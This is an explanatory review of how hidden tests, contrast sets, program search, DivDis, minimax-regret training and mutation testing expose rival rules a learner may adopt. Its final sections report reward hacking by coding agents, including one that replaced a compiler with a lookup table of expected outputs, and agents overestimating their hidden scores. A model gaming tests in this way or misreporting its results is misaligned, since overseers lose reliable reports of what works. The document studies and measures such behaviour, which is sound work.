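Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, reassessed the question with a broader test. It covers four areas of grammar in nine subcategories, each with 500 pairs of sentences. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the higher probability to the grammatical sentence, so guessing would score 50%. The training sets contained 10 to 100 million words of speech and simple writing. The researchers filtered some of these sets to remove sentences that directly favour the structural rule for questions or reflexives. The table gives the average accuracy of their Transformers.

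| Area of grammar | 10 million words, direct evidence removed | 100 million words, nothing removed |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | 55.7% | 51.9% |
| What "herself" can refer to | 52.8% | 73.1% |
| Where a question word can move from | 68.2% | 81.5% |
| When "want to" can become "wanna" | 77.7% | 92.1% |

Every figure in the first column is above chance, which counts against the claim that a learner without innate grammar could make no progress on so little input. Ten times more text improved scores in three areas but not on questions, where the result at 100 million words is indistinguishable from guessing. Children improve from 38% to 80% on such questions between the ages of about three and six, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. The items can be answered, since GPT-5.4, a much larger model, scored above 90% in all nine subcategories.

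A 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four and has no representation of clauses, scored 60.7% on the study's question items after training on 10 million words. One pair contrasts "Will the man who the boy did see leave?" with "Did the man who the boy see will leave?" The second sentence contains "see will leave", which is an unlikely sequence even for a model that uses only a few words of context. A score of 60% on these items is therefore weak evidence of a structural rule. A quick way to find such cues before anyone relies on a new test is to run it on a model that can't express the intended rule.

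### Contrast sets

Pairs of nearly identical items are useful outside grammar too. A *contrast set* consists of a test item and a few copies of it, in each of which the tester has made a small edit that changes the correct answer. Starting from [3, 8, 9], which gives 9, the teacher could write:

- [3, 12, 9], which gives 12. "Last number" and "the larger of the two ends" still give 9.
- [10, 8, 9], which gives 10. "Last number" still gives 9, but "the larger of the two ends" gives 10.
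- [3, 8, 11], which gives 11 under all three rules.

The lists have the same length and share two of their three numbers, so those features cannot explain why a learner gets one right and another wrong. If the learner's answer stays at 9 when the middle number changes from 8 to 12, it has probably ignored that number. The tester can choose to give credit only when every item in the set is right, as Warstadt and Bowman did with their pairs, so that a learner that gives the same answer to every version scores zero.

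It also helps to make edits that don't change the correct answer, because they catch a learner that responds to something irrelevant. For example, swapping the last two numbers of [3, 8, 9] gives [3, 9, 8]. The correct answer is still 9, but the rule "last number" now gives 8. Edits that do change the correct answer catch a learner that ignores something relevant.

The tester has to work out the answer again after every edit, because an edit meant to change the answer may leave it unchanged, which would make the key wrong. The edited items also stay close to the originals, so a contrast set that starts from three-number lists cannot show what the learner does with a list of twenty.

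### Why diagnostic items alone mislead

Suppose the teacher suspects "last number" and writes a test using only descending lists, such as [9, 6, 2] and [8, 5, 1]. "Last number" would score zero. But the largest number in a descending list is always first, so "the larger of the two ends" would score 100%. Adding the list [5, 9, 2] would detect this second wrong rule, which gives 5 when the right answer is 9.

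Descending lists cause more trouble if the teacher also uses them to correct the learner. A learner that practises only on these corrections could switch to "first number", which fits all of them. It would then score 100% on the descending test and fail on the ascending lists it used to get right. The original visible examples contradict "first number", but further training may undo what the learner learned from them. A *replacement rule* is a wrong rule that a learner picks up while losing an earlier one. In this case, ascending neighbour items would reveal it.

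In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) found replacement rules in Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model with about four billion parameters. They fine-tuned the model to misread "at most n" as "less than n", then tested whether *self-play* would remove the error. In self-play, a model writes its own tasks and learns from those of its solutions that match an answer key.

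Their test for this misreading had 100 diagnostic items and 50 neighbour items, which they call controls. If the limit is 9, the list [3, 9, 12] is diagnostic because two of its numbers are at most 9 but only one is less than 9. The list [3, 8, 12] is a neighbour item because it does not contain the limit, so both readings give a count of two.

Answer keys computed by the misled model's own code repeated its error, so the main comparison used a key from a copy of the model without the planted misreading. For the four runs with that key, the next table shows the share of sampled answers that were right on the diagnostic items and the share that were too high on the neighbour items, before self-play and after three rounds.

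| Run | Right on diagnostic items | Too high on neighbour items |
|---|---|---|
| Strong planting, first seed | 3% → 58% | 7% → 38% |
| Strong planting, second seed | 3% → 28% | 6% → 24% |
| Weak planting, first seed | 5% → 23% | 1% → 24% |
| Weak planting, second seed | 5% → 29% | 1% → 18% |

The model was losing the planted error and learning a new one. In the first run, which lasted six rounds, it reached 88% on the diagnostic items, but 46% of its answers to the neighbour items were too high. In the comparison runs without the corrective key, the share of answers that were too high never exceeded 7%.

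The model overcounted only when the list contained a number above the limit, and most often when the next number up was exactly one more than the limit. In one case it included 17 among the prices "at most 16". Chauhan and colleagues think the model was increasingly counting the nearest value above the limit as well. With a limit of 9, the rule "count up to the nearest number at or above the limit" correctly gives two for [3, 9, 12] but wrongly gives three for [3, 8, 12].

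Counting right answers on the neighbour items would not always have revealed the new rule. In the weakly planted runs, the model's single most likely answer was right on 37 to 39 of the 50 items after three rounds, compared with 36 before. The rule showed up in those runs only in the direction of the errors among the sampled answers. In the six-round run, where the rule had become stronger, the number right fell from 37 to 23.

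The model's own tasks are a likely cause. Of the 10,924 tasks it wrote on this topic with the corrective key, only four had a list without the limit, so almost every correction fitted the replacement rule as well as the true one. Another possible cause is that training selected solutions by their final answer alone. In 11% of the solutions the researchers could analyse, the model had listed a number above the limit and still reached the right count. The examples used to plant the error might also have contributed, since the limit appeared in every list. Chauhan and colleagues can't separate these causes.

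The researchers tried to supply the missing cases by asking the model for tasks in which the limit was absent from the list. None of the 2,061 tasks that they could check met this requirement. The model often left the limit in the list and put the request into the task's wording instead, for example by adding that the limit itself does not count. An automatic filter accepted these tasks as neighbour items because two answer keys agreed on them. The experiment therefore did not test whether training on real neighbour items prevents replacement rules. A short script that checked each list for the limit would have caught the mistake.

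The model also made some mistakes about the programming language Python that nobody had planted. Python rounds a number ending in .5 to the nearest even whole number, so 54.5 becomes 54 and 55.5 becomes 56, but the model tended to round 54.5 to 55. Self-play with answers from running the code largely corrected this. But in one of the two runs, and not the other, the model then rounded numbers like 55.5 down more often, in 22% of samples compared with 6% before.

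After a similar correction to how it calculated remainders, the model more often gave the remainder of −90 divided by 9 as 9 instead of 0. That error also became more common in a comparison run with no relevant training examples, so the correction cannot be the only cause.

The "at most" result is the best supported of these, but it comes from one small model and four runs, which started from two planted versions. The six-round figures come from a single run. The researchers planted the misreading with examples that always included the limit, so they partly created the shortage of neighbour cases. A model with a misreading that arose naturally might write more varied tasks and be less likely to learn this replacement rule.

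### Rivals that nobody listed

A learner can pass a well-designed test without having the intended rule, because another surface rule may give the same answers on the test items. Warstadt and Bowman raise this objection to their own work. In the question pairs shown earlier, the acceptable sentences contain "who is" and the unacceptable ones contain "who going". A classifier could get both training and test pairs right by looking for an auxiliary next to "who", without identifying the main clause. They anticipated this rule and included acceptable sentences on which it fails, such as "Has the man who went seen the cat?" They accept that other surface rules probably remain and that no test of this kind can exclude them all.

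Yedetore and colleagues point out that a network could have passed their six-way test with a "last auxiliary" rule, because the main auxiliary was always the last one in the statement. The networks failed, so this did not affect their conclusion. They regard success on their tests as necessary but not sufficient for human-like learning, so a failure supports a stronger conclusion than a pass.

The list test has the same kind of gap. "The larger of the last two numbers" fits all three visible examples and also gives the right answer for [5, 9, 2], [4, 7, 8, 2] and [3, 12, 9], so the lists that exposed "the larger of the two ends" don't expose this rule. The descending list [9, 6, 2] does, because the rule wrongly gives 6.

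A designer can rule out many such rivals at once by varying features that don't affect the intended rule's answer. For lists, this can mean shuffling the numbers, because a rule that doesn't use every position will then usually fail on at least one list. For questions, a similar test item is the statement "The man who is going has seen the cat who was sleeping". The main auxiliary is the second of three, so choosing the first or the last auxiliary gives the wrong question. A designer who has thought of a specific surface rule can include examples that contradict it in both the training data and the test.

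Repeating the experiment in unrelated areas makes it less likely that a surface rule matches the structural rule by coincidence. A classifier can label a pair of sentences in four ways, so Warstadt and Bowman assume that an arbitrary surface rule has a 1 in 4 chance of matching in any one experiment. The chance of a match in at least three of four experiments is then 13/256, or about 5%. The estimate depends on all four labellings being equally likely and on the experiments being independent. The four sets of sentences came from similar templates, and a surface cue common to several of them would make the true chance higher.

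Another check is to test a network that was not pretrained on ordinary text. If BERT's preference for structure came from pretraining, this network should do worse on the same items. If it does equally well, the items probably contain a surface cue. Warstadt and Bowman left this comparison for later work, but they cite an earlier study of a similar question task in which five of six network designs without pretraining preferred the word-order rule.

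All these measures work best against rival rules the designer can imagine. When the possible rules can be written in a small formal language, a program can search for rivals the designer missed.

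## Finding rival rules and separating inputs by algorithm

Hand-written test items can miss any rival rule that their designer did not think of. A program can also search for rivals, and its method depends on whether it can check every possible rule, can only sample them, or has to test a neural network whose rules nobody can write down.

### Searching for an input that separates two rules

In *program synthesis*, a computer writes a program from a specification, which is often just a few inputs with their outputs. A synthesiser works in a fixed language, so the version space is a definite set that it can search. Besides the language and the visible examples, the method needs someone, usually the user, who can give the right answer for a new input. It repeats four steps:

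1. Search for two programs that fit every example so far but give different answers on some input, called a *distinguishing input*.
2. Ask the user for the right answer to that input.
3. Add the answer to the examples, and discard every program that gets it wrong.
4. Stop when no two of the remaining programs differ on any input.

The output is one program, or several that differ only in wording.

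Suppose the language contains four rules that fit the teacher's examples: "largest number", "last number", "the larger of the two ends" and "largest odd number". The search might start with "last number" and "largest odd number" and find [3, 6, 8], for which they give 8 and 3. The teacher answers 8, which eliminates "largest odd number". The list [9, 2, 6] then separates "last number" from "the larger of the two ends", and the answer 9 eliminates "last number". Finally, [5, 9, 2] separates the remaining two rules, and the answer 9 leaves only "largest number".

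A tester has an easier task, because one of the two programs can always be the intended one. The tester then searches only for a rival and an input that the rival gets wrong, and keeps that input hidden from the learner. The three lists above would make a complete held-out set for this language, because a learner that follows one of the four rules and gets all three lists right must have the intended rule.

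The guarantee covers only rules that the language can express. "The largest of the first three numbers" also gives the right answer for all three lists, but the search can't find that rule if the language can't express it.

A language with infinitely many rules causes another problem. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) studies a closely related loop, in which the learner proposes a program and receives a counterexample if the program is wrong. The loop always ends if the language is finite but may never end if it is infinite. For example, the earlier rule stops returning the largest number once a list has fifty numbers, but a language could allow any cut-off *k*. A list of ten numbers can refute the rules with *k* up to ten, but it leaves infinitely many others.

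Jha and Seshia prove that, for finite languages, the number of counterexamples needed is at least the *teaching dimension*. This dimension is the number of examples a well-informed teacher would need to single out the hardest rule in the language. It is one for the four list rules, because each gives a different answer for [4, 7, 8, 2]. The search above used three lists because it considered only one pair of rules at a time.

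The method also depends on correct answers, because step 3 permanently discards the intended program if the user makes a mistake. In *Choose, Don't Label*, Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that people often make such mistakes when labeling complicated inputs. Their tool, Socrates, gives users multiple-choice questions about imaginary inputs instead.

In their example, a user called Alice wants to blur every face in her photographs except her own, and supplies one edited photograph. Several programs fit it. Socrates describes a new photograph with three people in it. Alice is blonde and smiling but not on the far left. Person X is smiling and on the far left but not blonde. Person Y is blonde but neither smiling nor on the far left. Socrates then asks which faces should stay clear, and each program predicts a different answer:

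| Program | Faces left clear |
|---|---|
| Blur everyone except Alice | Alice |
| Blur everyone who is not smiling | Alice and X |
| Blur everyone who is not blonde | Alice and Y |
| Blur everyone who is not on the far left | X |

To construct such a question, Socrates works out the conditions under which each pair of programs must differ. It looks for a simple condition that separates as many pairs as possible, then sorts the programs into at most four groups of similar size, one for each answer. Any answer the user chooses therefore lets Socrates discard a large share of the programs.

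Barnaby and colleagues tested Socrates on editing tables, transforming data files, editing batches of images and searching for images. Socrates found the intended program in every task, while earlier methods failed on up to 36% of them. Users also answered its questions 38% more accurately. The method assumes that the intended program is among the candidates at the start.

### Choosing the input with the most uncertain answer

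Comparing every pair of programs is impossible in a large language. *Information-theoretic User Interaction* (Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues, 2020) cites a finding that a practical language for transforming data can contain up to 10²⁰ programs that fit a single example. Its method samples those programs and asks about the input on which the sampled programs' answers are most spread out. Machine learning researchers call this approach *query by committee*, with the sampled programs as the committee.

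The method needs a way to sample fitting programs, a probability for each one and a pool of possible inputs. For each input, it adds up the probabilities of the programs that give each answer. It then calculates the *entropy* of the answers, which measures how uncertain the answer is:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the total probability of the programs that give answer *a*. The method asks the user about the input with the highest entropy, discards the programs that got it wrong, takes a new sample and repeats. It stops when little uncertainty remains and returns the most probable program.

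If each of the four list rules has a probability of 1/4, the entropy for [5, 9, 2] is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits, because two rules give 9, one gives 5 and one gives 2. For [4, 7, 8, 2], every rule gives a different answer, so the entropy is 4 × ¼ × 2 = 2 bits. The method would therefore choose [4, 7, 8, 2].

| List | Largest (intended) | Last | Larger of the two ends | Largest odd | Entropy |
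|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 7, 8, 2] | 8 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 2 bits |
| [5, 9, 2] | 9 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 1.5 bits |
| [9, 6, 2] | 9 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 0.81 bits |
| [3, 8, 5] | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.81 bits |

Picking the list whose answer has the highest entropy makes sense because each rule gives only one answer to each list. The entropy of the answer therefore equals the average amount of uncertainty about the rule that the answer removes. Four equally likely rules start with 2 bits of uncertainty. Asking about [4, 7, 8, 2] removes all of it, while asking about [5, 9, 2] leaves 0.5 bits on average, because half the time the answer is 9 and two rules remain.

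Entropy suits a user who doesn't yet know which program is right. A tester who knows the intended rule can do better by counting how many rivals an input refutes. The last two lists in the table have the same entropy, but [9, 6, 2] refutes only "last number", while [3, 8, 5] refutes all three rivals. For checking whether the learner has the intended rule, [3, 8, 5] is as good as [4, 7, 8, 2], but only the second list shows which rival the learner used.

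Choosing the best input at each step does not always give the shortest series of questions. Tiwari and colleagues prove that finding the shortest series is NP-hard, so no known method does this efficiently in every case. A more serious risk for a tester is that the sample contains no program of the dangerous kind. If such programs have a total probability of 1% and the tester draws 100 programs independently, the sample will miss them all 37% of the time. The method could then stop with an apparently certain answer.

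The pool of inputs also matters. Tiwari and colleagues' method aims for a program that is right on the data the user supplies. If that data consists entirely of ascending lists, the method can meet that goal without querying [9, 2, 6].

### Training models to disagree

Neither method works directly on a large neural network, because nobody can list the rules it could learn. A developer could instead train several networks and look for inputs on which they disagree. But networks trained in the same way often rely on the same easy feature and so get the same inputs wrong.

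Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, looked for rival rules by training models to disagree. Their method, DivDis, needs labelled training data and separate unlabelled data in which the rival features don't always occur together. In their example, every cow in the labelled photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a classifier could label them all correctly by recognising either the animal or the background. The two rules would label a photograph of a cow in the desert differently, and DivDis can use that photograph without a label.

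The method has two stages. In the first, one network has several outputs, called heads, each of which makes its own prediction. Training minimises the sum of three terms:

- each head's error on the labelled data
- the *mutual information* between each pair of heads on the unlabelled data, which measures how much one head's prediction says about the other's
- a penalty for any head whose mix of predicted labels is far from the expected mix, such as a head that calls every unlabelled photograph a cow

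The second term penalizes mutual information between two heads' predictions, which is zero only if the predictions are statistically independent. This encourages the heads to use different features. Rewarding disagreement alone would not be enough, because a head that always predicted the opposite of another would disagree everywhere while relying on the same feature. Those two heads would have high mutual information, because one prediction would completely determine the other.

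In the second stage, the developer labels the few unlabelled items on which the heads disagree most and keeps the head that gets the most of them right. For example, the labelled items could be number lists in ascending order and the unlabelled items shuffled lists. One head might then learn the rule "last number" and another "largest number", and a label for [9, 2, 6] would show which head to keep.

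Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photographs of birds. In the training set, every waterbird had a water background and every landbird a land background, while the unlabelled set included the other combinations. They measured each model's accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it did worst. DivDis with two heads scored 82.4%. Two independently trained networks scored only 36.0%, even though the researchers used the same labelling step to choose between them. The labels helped little because neither network had learned a good rule.

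DivDis also did better with four labelled photographs from the second collection than two methods that used 128 to adjust an ordinary network.

Results were weaker on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. When developers could tune each method using labels for the hardest group, DivDis scored 55.0% on that group and an earlier method called JTT scored 81.1%. When they tuned on average accuracy alone, DivDis still scored 55.0%, but JTT fell to 40.6%.

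The method fails if the unlabelled photographs pair animals with backgrounds in the same way as the training data, because then no photograph can distinguish a rule based on the animal from one based on the background. With only two heads, the method can also miss a third rule that fits the training data. A developer who uses the disagreements to choose a head needs fresh items for the final test.

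### Letting an adversary choose the training environments

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns how to act in an environment, rather than how to label inputs, from the rewards it receives. The rival to the intended rule is then a *proxy goal*, which leads to the same best behaviour as the intended goal in most training environments but not in some new ones. Researchers call it *goal misgeneralization* when the agent stays competent in a new environment but behaves as if it were pursuing the proxy goal.

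Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use the example of a mouse that must find cheese in a maze. In most training mazes, or levels, the cheese is in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" works as well as "go to the cheese". Only a level with the cheese elsewhere, which the researchers call a *distinguishing level*, can separate the two goals.

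Ordinary training maximises the average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and a share α of the levels are distinguishing. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the rest, so its average reward is within α of the best possible. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it can stop at the policy of always going to the corner. Ordinary training can therefore produce the wrong goal, though it won't necessarily do so.

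The alternative uses *regret*, which is the best reward possible in a level minus the reward the agent gets there. An adversary picks the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains on them. If a mouse always goes to the corner, regret is zero when the cheese is there and high when it is elsewhere, so the adversary picks levels with the cheese elsewhere without knowing the proxy goal. This is called *minimax regret* because the agent minimises the regret that the adversary maximises.

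Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this method avoids the problem when the adversary is ideal. In their basic setting, the agent can see the whole level, so some policy has zero regret on every level. A policy within ε of the minimax optimum therefore has regret of at most ε on every possible level, and the same bound holds for any mix of levels.

In practice, the adversary generates levels, estimates the agent's regret on each and stores the levels with the highest regret for training. A more advanced version, ACCEL, also randomly edits stored levels to produce similar ones. The output is a trained agent and a store of levels on which it recently did badly.

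The researchers compared these methods with ordinary training in three small grid worlds, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They then scored the agents on 256 distinguishing levels.

| World | True goal | Proxy goal or behaviour | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
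| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests with keys | Collect more keys than needed | About 10% |

In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method learned the right goal when only 1% of the levels were distinguishing. The strongest combination, ACCEL with an exact calculation of the best possible reward, learned the right goal in all three worlds at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, even 1 in 100,000.

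That exact calculation is possible because the worlds are small enough for a program to solve each level. In more complex worlds, the adversary has to estimate a level's best possible reward, for example by taking the highest reward the agent has ever got on it. In Keys and Chests, the distinguishing levels have few chests, so an agent rarely gets a high reward by chance and the estimated regret is too low. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

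The adversary also needs access to distinguishing levels. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so when the share of distinguishing levels was zero, no method could find any. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits such as moving the cheese away from the corner, the mouse could learn the right goal under ACCEL even with a share of zero. This approach assumes that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels. If the reward there also favours the corner, a mouse that goes to the corner has no regret.

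### Scoring the held-out set with wrong programs

Searching for separating inputs can improve a held-out set, and *mutation testing* can measure how good the set is. A tester makes small changes to a correct program to produce wrong versions, called *mutants*, and runs the tests on them. The *mutation score* is the fraction of mutants the tests reject, preferably after excluding any mutants that still behave correctly. To measure a held-out set, the tester should count only mutants that pass the visible tests, because the visible tests already reject the others.

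Suppose the teacher's program takes the first number in a list as the best so far, goes through the rest in order, and replaces the best whenever it finds a larger number. The next table shows five changes to this program and how the resulting programs do on the visible examples and on the four lists the teacher wrote earlier: [4, 7, 8, 2], [5, 9, 2], [9, 6, 2] and [2, 6, 9].

| Change | What the program returns | Visible examples | Four hidden lists |
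|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the best when a number is smaller | Smallest number | Fails | Not needed |
| Replace the best every time | Last number | Passes | Fails |
| Start from 0, not from the first number | Largest number, or 0 if all are negative | Passes | Passes |
| Stop after the third number | Largest of the first three | Passes | Passes |
| Also replace the best when a number is equal | Largest number | Passes | Passes |

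The first mutant fails a visible test, so it can't be used to evaluate the hidden lists. The last is an *equivalent mutant*, which always gives the right answer, so no test should reject it. The other three are wrong, and the hidden lists reject only one of them. The lists did well against the rivals the teacher had in mind, but their mutation score is only 1 in 3. Adding [1, 5, 2, 8] and [−3, −5] would raise it to 3 in 3 if the intended rule covers negative numbers.

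Traditional tools make such changes by fixed rules, such as swapping one comparison sign for another. Most of the results fail the visible tests or don't run. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) instead gave a language model the problem, a correct solution and the visible tests, and asked it to introduce one subtle mistake that those tests would miss. They used 164 Python problems from HumanEval and 378 from MBPP, and checked the mutants against EvalPlus, a much larger collection of tests for the same problems.

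When shown the visible tests, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced a mutant that passed them and failed the larger set for 87.8% of the HumanEval problems. Without seeing them, it did so for 12.2%. On MBPP, the figures were 79.1% and 23.0%. The weakest model, GPT 4.1 Mini, reached 31.7% on HumanEval with the tests and 5.5% without them.

The rule-based tool mutmut had a success rate of 4.4% on HumanEval. But it made about 18 mutants per problem while the language models made one, so its total of 126 useful mutants was not far below Gemini's 144. Seeing the tests mattered less if the model could try again. With up to two more attempts and a report on what had gone wrong, Gemini succeeded on 83.5% of HumanEval problems without seeing the tests at first, compared with 98.2% when it saw them.

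Sixty-five of Gemini's mutants also passed the larger set. One of the researchers examined them all by hand and judged that 49 were real bugs, nine were equivalent to the correct program and seven exploited an unclear problem statement. One of the bugs was in a program that counts how often a piece of text occurs in a longer text, and the larger set had no test that searched for an empty piece of text.

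These counts also give a mutation score for the larger test set. With the equivalent and unclear cases excluded, it rejected 144 of 151 wrong programs (95%) on HumanEval and 299 of 341 (88%) on MBPP. Both scores depend on one person's judgement and on mistakes from one model.

### Whether mutation scores predict the detection of real faults

A high mutation score is useful only if tests that reject artificial mistakes also catch real ones. An older study by Papadakis and colleagues found that much of the link between the two disappears when test sets are the same size, since larger sets catch more mistakes of both kinds. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) examined this link using 101,123 tests that 11 language models wrote for 318 Java methods, each with a known real bug and a corrected version.

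Models whose tests had higher mutation scores also tended to catch more of the real bugs when they wrote tests from the corrected code. The correlation across models was 0.863, and it remained between 0.70 and 0.83 when the researchers fixed the number of tests per method. But the correlation is based on only 13 data points, one for each model and setting, and a stronger model may write tests that do well on both measures. *Branch coverage*, the share of a program's yes-or-no decisions that the tests exercise both ways, had almost the same correlation with real bugs, at 0.861.

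The correlation was weak among test sets written by the same model. A mutation score may therefore help a tester choose a model to write the tests, but it is a poor guide to which of that model's test sets is better.

The tests came from correct code, which suits a tester who has a correct solution. If the code already contains the bug, the usual method, mutation testing, does not apply, because it requires every test to pass on the original program and would therefore discard the tests that expose the bug.

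Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, reached a more sceptical conclusion about mistakes in code written by language models. They collected 6,066 faulty programs and had language models write tests for them. They then repeatedly drew small sets of tests that matched the mutation score or coverage of the whole test collection.

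The study distinguishes between triggering a fault and detecting it. A test *triggers* a fault if its input makes the faulty program give a different answer from a correct one. It *detects* the fault if the test's expected answer also shows that the program is wrong. Test sets chosen for their mutation score triggered 32.2% of the faults on average, compared with 38.9% for branch coverage and 32.9% for *statement coverage*, the share of a program's instructions that the tests run. All three detected only about 1% to 2% of the faults. The abstract describes mutation testing as marginally ahead, but these averages do not support that.

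Most of the gap between triggering and detecting comes from wrong expected answers. The models wrote the tests while looking at faulty code and often copied its behaviour into the expected answers. When Hamidi and colleagues gave them only the task description, detection improved by about 6.6% on average. A tester who computes the expected answers from the intended rule avoids this problem, so the triggering figures are more relevant to a held-out set.

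Those figures make the tests look worse than they would on ordinary mistakes, because Hamidi and colleagues discarded any fault that more than a quarter of the tests triggered, then kept only the hardest of the rest. On these hard faults, a test set with the highest available mutation score still missed about two-thirds. The researchers suggest that language models make different mistakes from the ones that traditional mutants imitate.

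A tester who wants to catch a learner's wrong rules should therefore include wrong programs that the learner, or similar learners, produced. Any wrong program that passes the held-out tests is useful whatever the overall score predicts, because the tester can search for an input on which it and the intended program give different outputs, then add that input to the held-out set.

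## Hidden tests for programs and other machine-checked answers

A coding agent is a language model that writes a program, runs tests on it, reads the failures and revises the program. The tests it can run are its visible examples, and it usually stops once they all pass. A developer can check whether the program does its job by hiding a second suite of tests from the agent and running it only at the end. The *visible-hidden gap* is the percentage of visible tests the program passes minus the percentage of hidden tests it passes.

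Suppose an agent has to write the teacher's list program and can run the three visible examples. The hidden tests use the lists [2, 6, 9], [9, 2, 6], [5, 9, 1] and [8, 3, 4]. A program that returns the last number passes every visible test and one hidden test in four, so its gap is 75 points. A lookup table passes every visible test and no hidden tests, so its gap is 100 points. A program that returns the smallest number fails every test in both suites, so its gap is zero. The gap measures only how far the visible score exceeds the hidden one, so the developer also needs the hidden score.

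*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) explains why such gaps are likely. Far more programs pass the visible tests than meet the *specification*, the description of what the program must do. An agent that can stop once those tests pass has no incentive to check whether its program also meets the specification.

More rounds of revision can't help if the visible tests reveal nothing to fix. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that passed all the visible tests of function and security failed the hidden ones, depending on the method. In one setting, the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the chance to revise 55 programs and changed none because all 55 already passed the visible tests, but five of them failed the hidden tests.

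### Hidden tests that combine features

How much we can learn from a gap between visible and hidden test scores depends on how the two sets of tests differ. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 programming tasks in which the visible tests check one feature at a time and the hidden tests combine features. In a database task, for example, one visible test may join two tables and another may group rows. A hidden test can join two tables, group the result and filter the groups in a single query.

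The tasks range from a reader for a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). Each comes with a specification and some starter code, and the tasks average 59 visible and 93 hidden tests. According to the specification, users will combine the features, so the hidden tests are meant to add no new requirements. A reference program passes both suites, so the tests do not contradict one another.

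The agents' visible scores were close to 100% in most settings, while their hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points between visible and hidden scores under three ways of organising its revisions. Gaps tended to be larger on larger tasks. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Length is only a rough guide to the gap because the fit was loose (R² = 0.21).

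Stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden scores, though even the strongest had one. Zhao and colleagues measured strength by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, which is a crude measure of programming ability. Every model's visible score was nearly perfect, so the gap was roughly 100 minus the hidden score. The smaller gaps therefore mainly mean that stronger models wrote programs that passed more hidden tests. They do not show that these models were less inclined to tailor their programs to the visible tests.

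The study calls its measure the "reward hacking gap". *Reward hacking* means getting a high score without doing the intended task. For example, in one run, an agent that had to write a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) instead produced a 2,900-line lookup table of expected outputs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure chose the table because it had the higher visible score.

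Such cases were rare. When the researchers read a selection of the programs, they more often found features that did not work together or unusual cases that the agent had missed. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because each command worked separately and could not use the others' results. Zhao and colleagues say that this was not deliberate.

A program that doesn't exploit the visible tests can also have a gap, because tests that combine features are harder. If each feature works 95% of the time, independently of the others, a test of one feature passes 95% of the time and a test of three passes 86% of the time, a gap of nine points.

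A compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision illustrates the same point. Its developers used their own collection of more than 900 test programs and never optimised the compiler for SpecBench. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible compiler tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the extra failures came from invalid programs, which the compiler accepted when it should have rejected them. The developers' collection contained only valid programs, so it never tested whether the compiler rejected invalid ones. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, but it looks more like an ordinary gap in testing.

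One possible remedy is to let the agent see some tests that combine features. In the database task, this cut the gap from 35 points to 9, although that task has only 11 hidden tests, so each is worth nine points. In the compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and in several others it hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that richer visible tests help when an agent could build the right program but has no sign that its current one is wrong. They may not help when combining the features is too difficult for the agent.

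### Gaps in newer agents

Newer models still do worse on hidden cases. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) gave agents 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or speeding up a database. A program scores each solution on measures such as speed, cost or accuracy, with no pass mark, and applies the same scoring rule to visible and hidden cases.

Scores on hidden cases were 18 points lower on average across the 21 tasks that allowed the comparison. The gap was 10 to 22 points for ten of the eleven models compared, and 35 points for the other, Gemini 4 Argon. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest hidden score, 54.6%. The tasks were unusually hard because Cole and colleagues rejected those on which leading agents already did well.

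The researchers also had the agents predict their hidden scores, and the predictions were 21 points too high on average. The agents therefore made no useful allowance for the gap, even though they knew the final cases would differ from the ones they had seen.

Visible scores were still informative. Picking the best of eight attempts at each task by hidden score gave the leading models a gain of 14 to 18 points over their average attempt. An agent that picked by its own visible scores kept about half of that gain. Visible scores can therefore help to choose between solutions even while overstating how good they all are.

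### Hiding a random share of the tests

A developer with only one collection of tests can hide some of them at random. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, did this with 154 hard problems from programming contests. They hid 30% of each problem's tests, up to a maximum of ten, and did not tell the agents. They then sorted the solutions into three classes:

- Solutions that pass every test, which should be correct.
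- Solutions that pass every visible test but fail at least one hidden test, which may be reward hacking.
- Solutions that fail a visible test, which should be honest failures.

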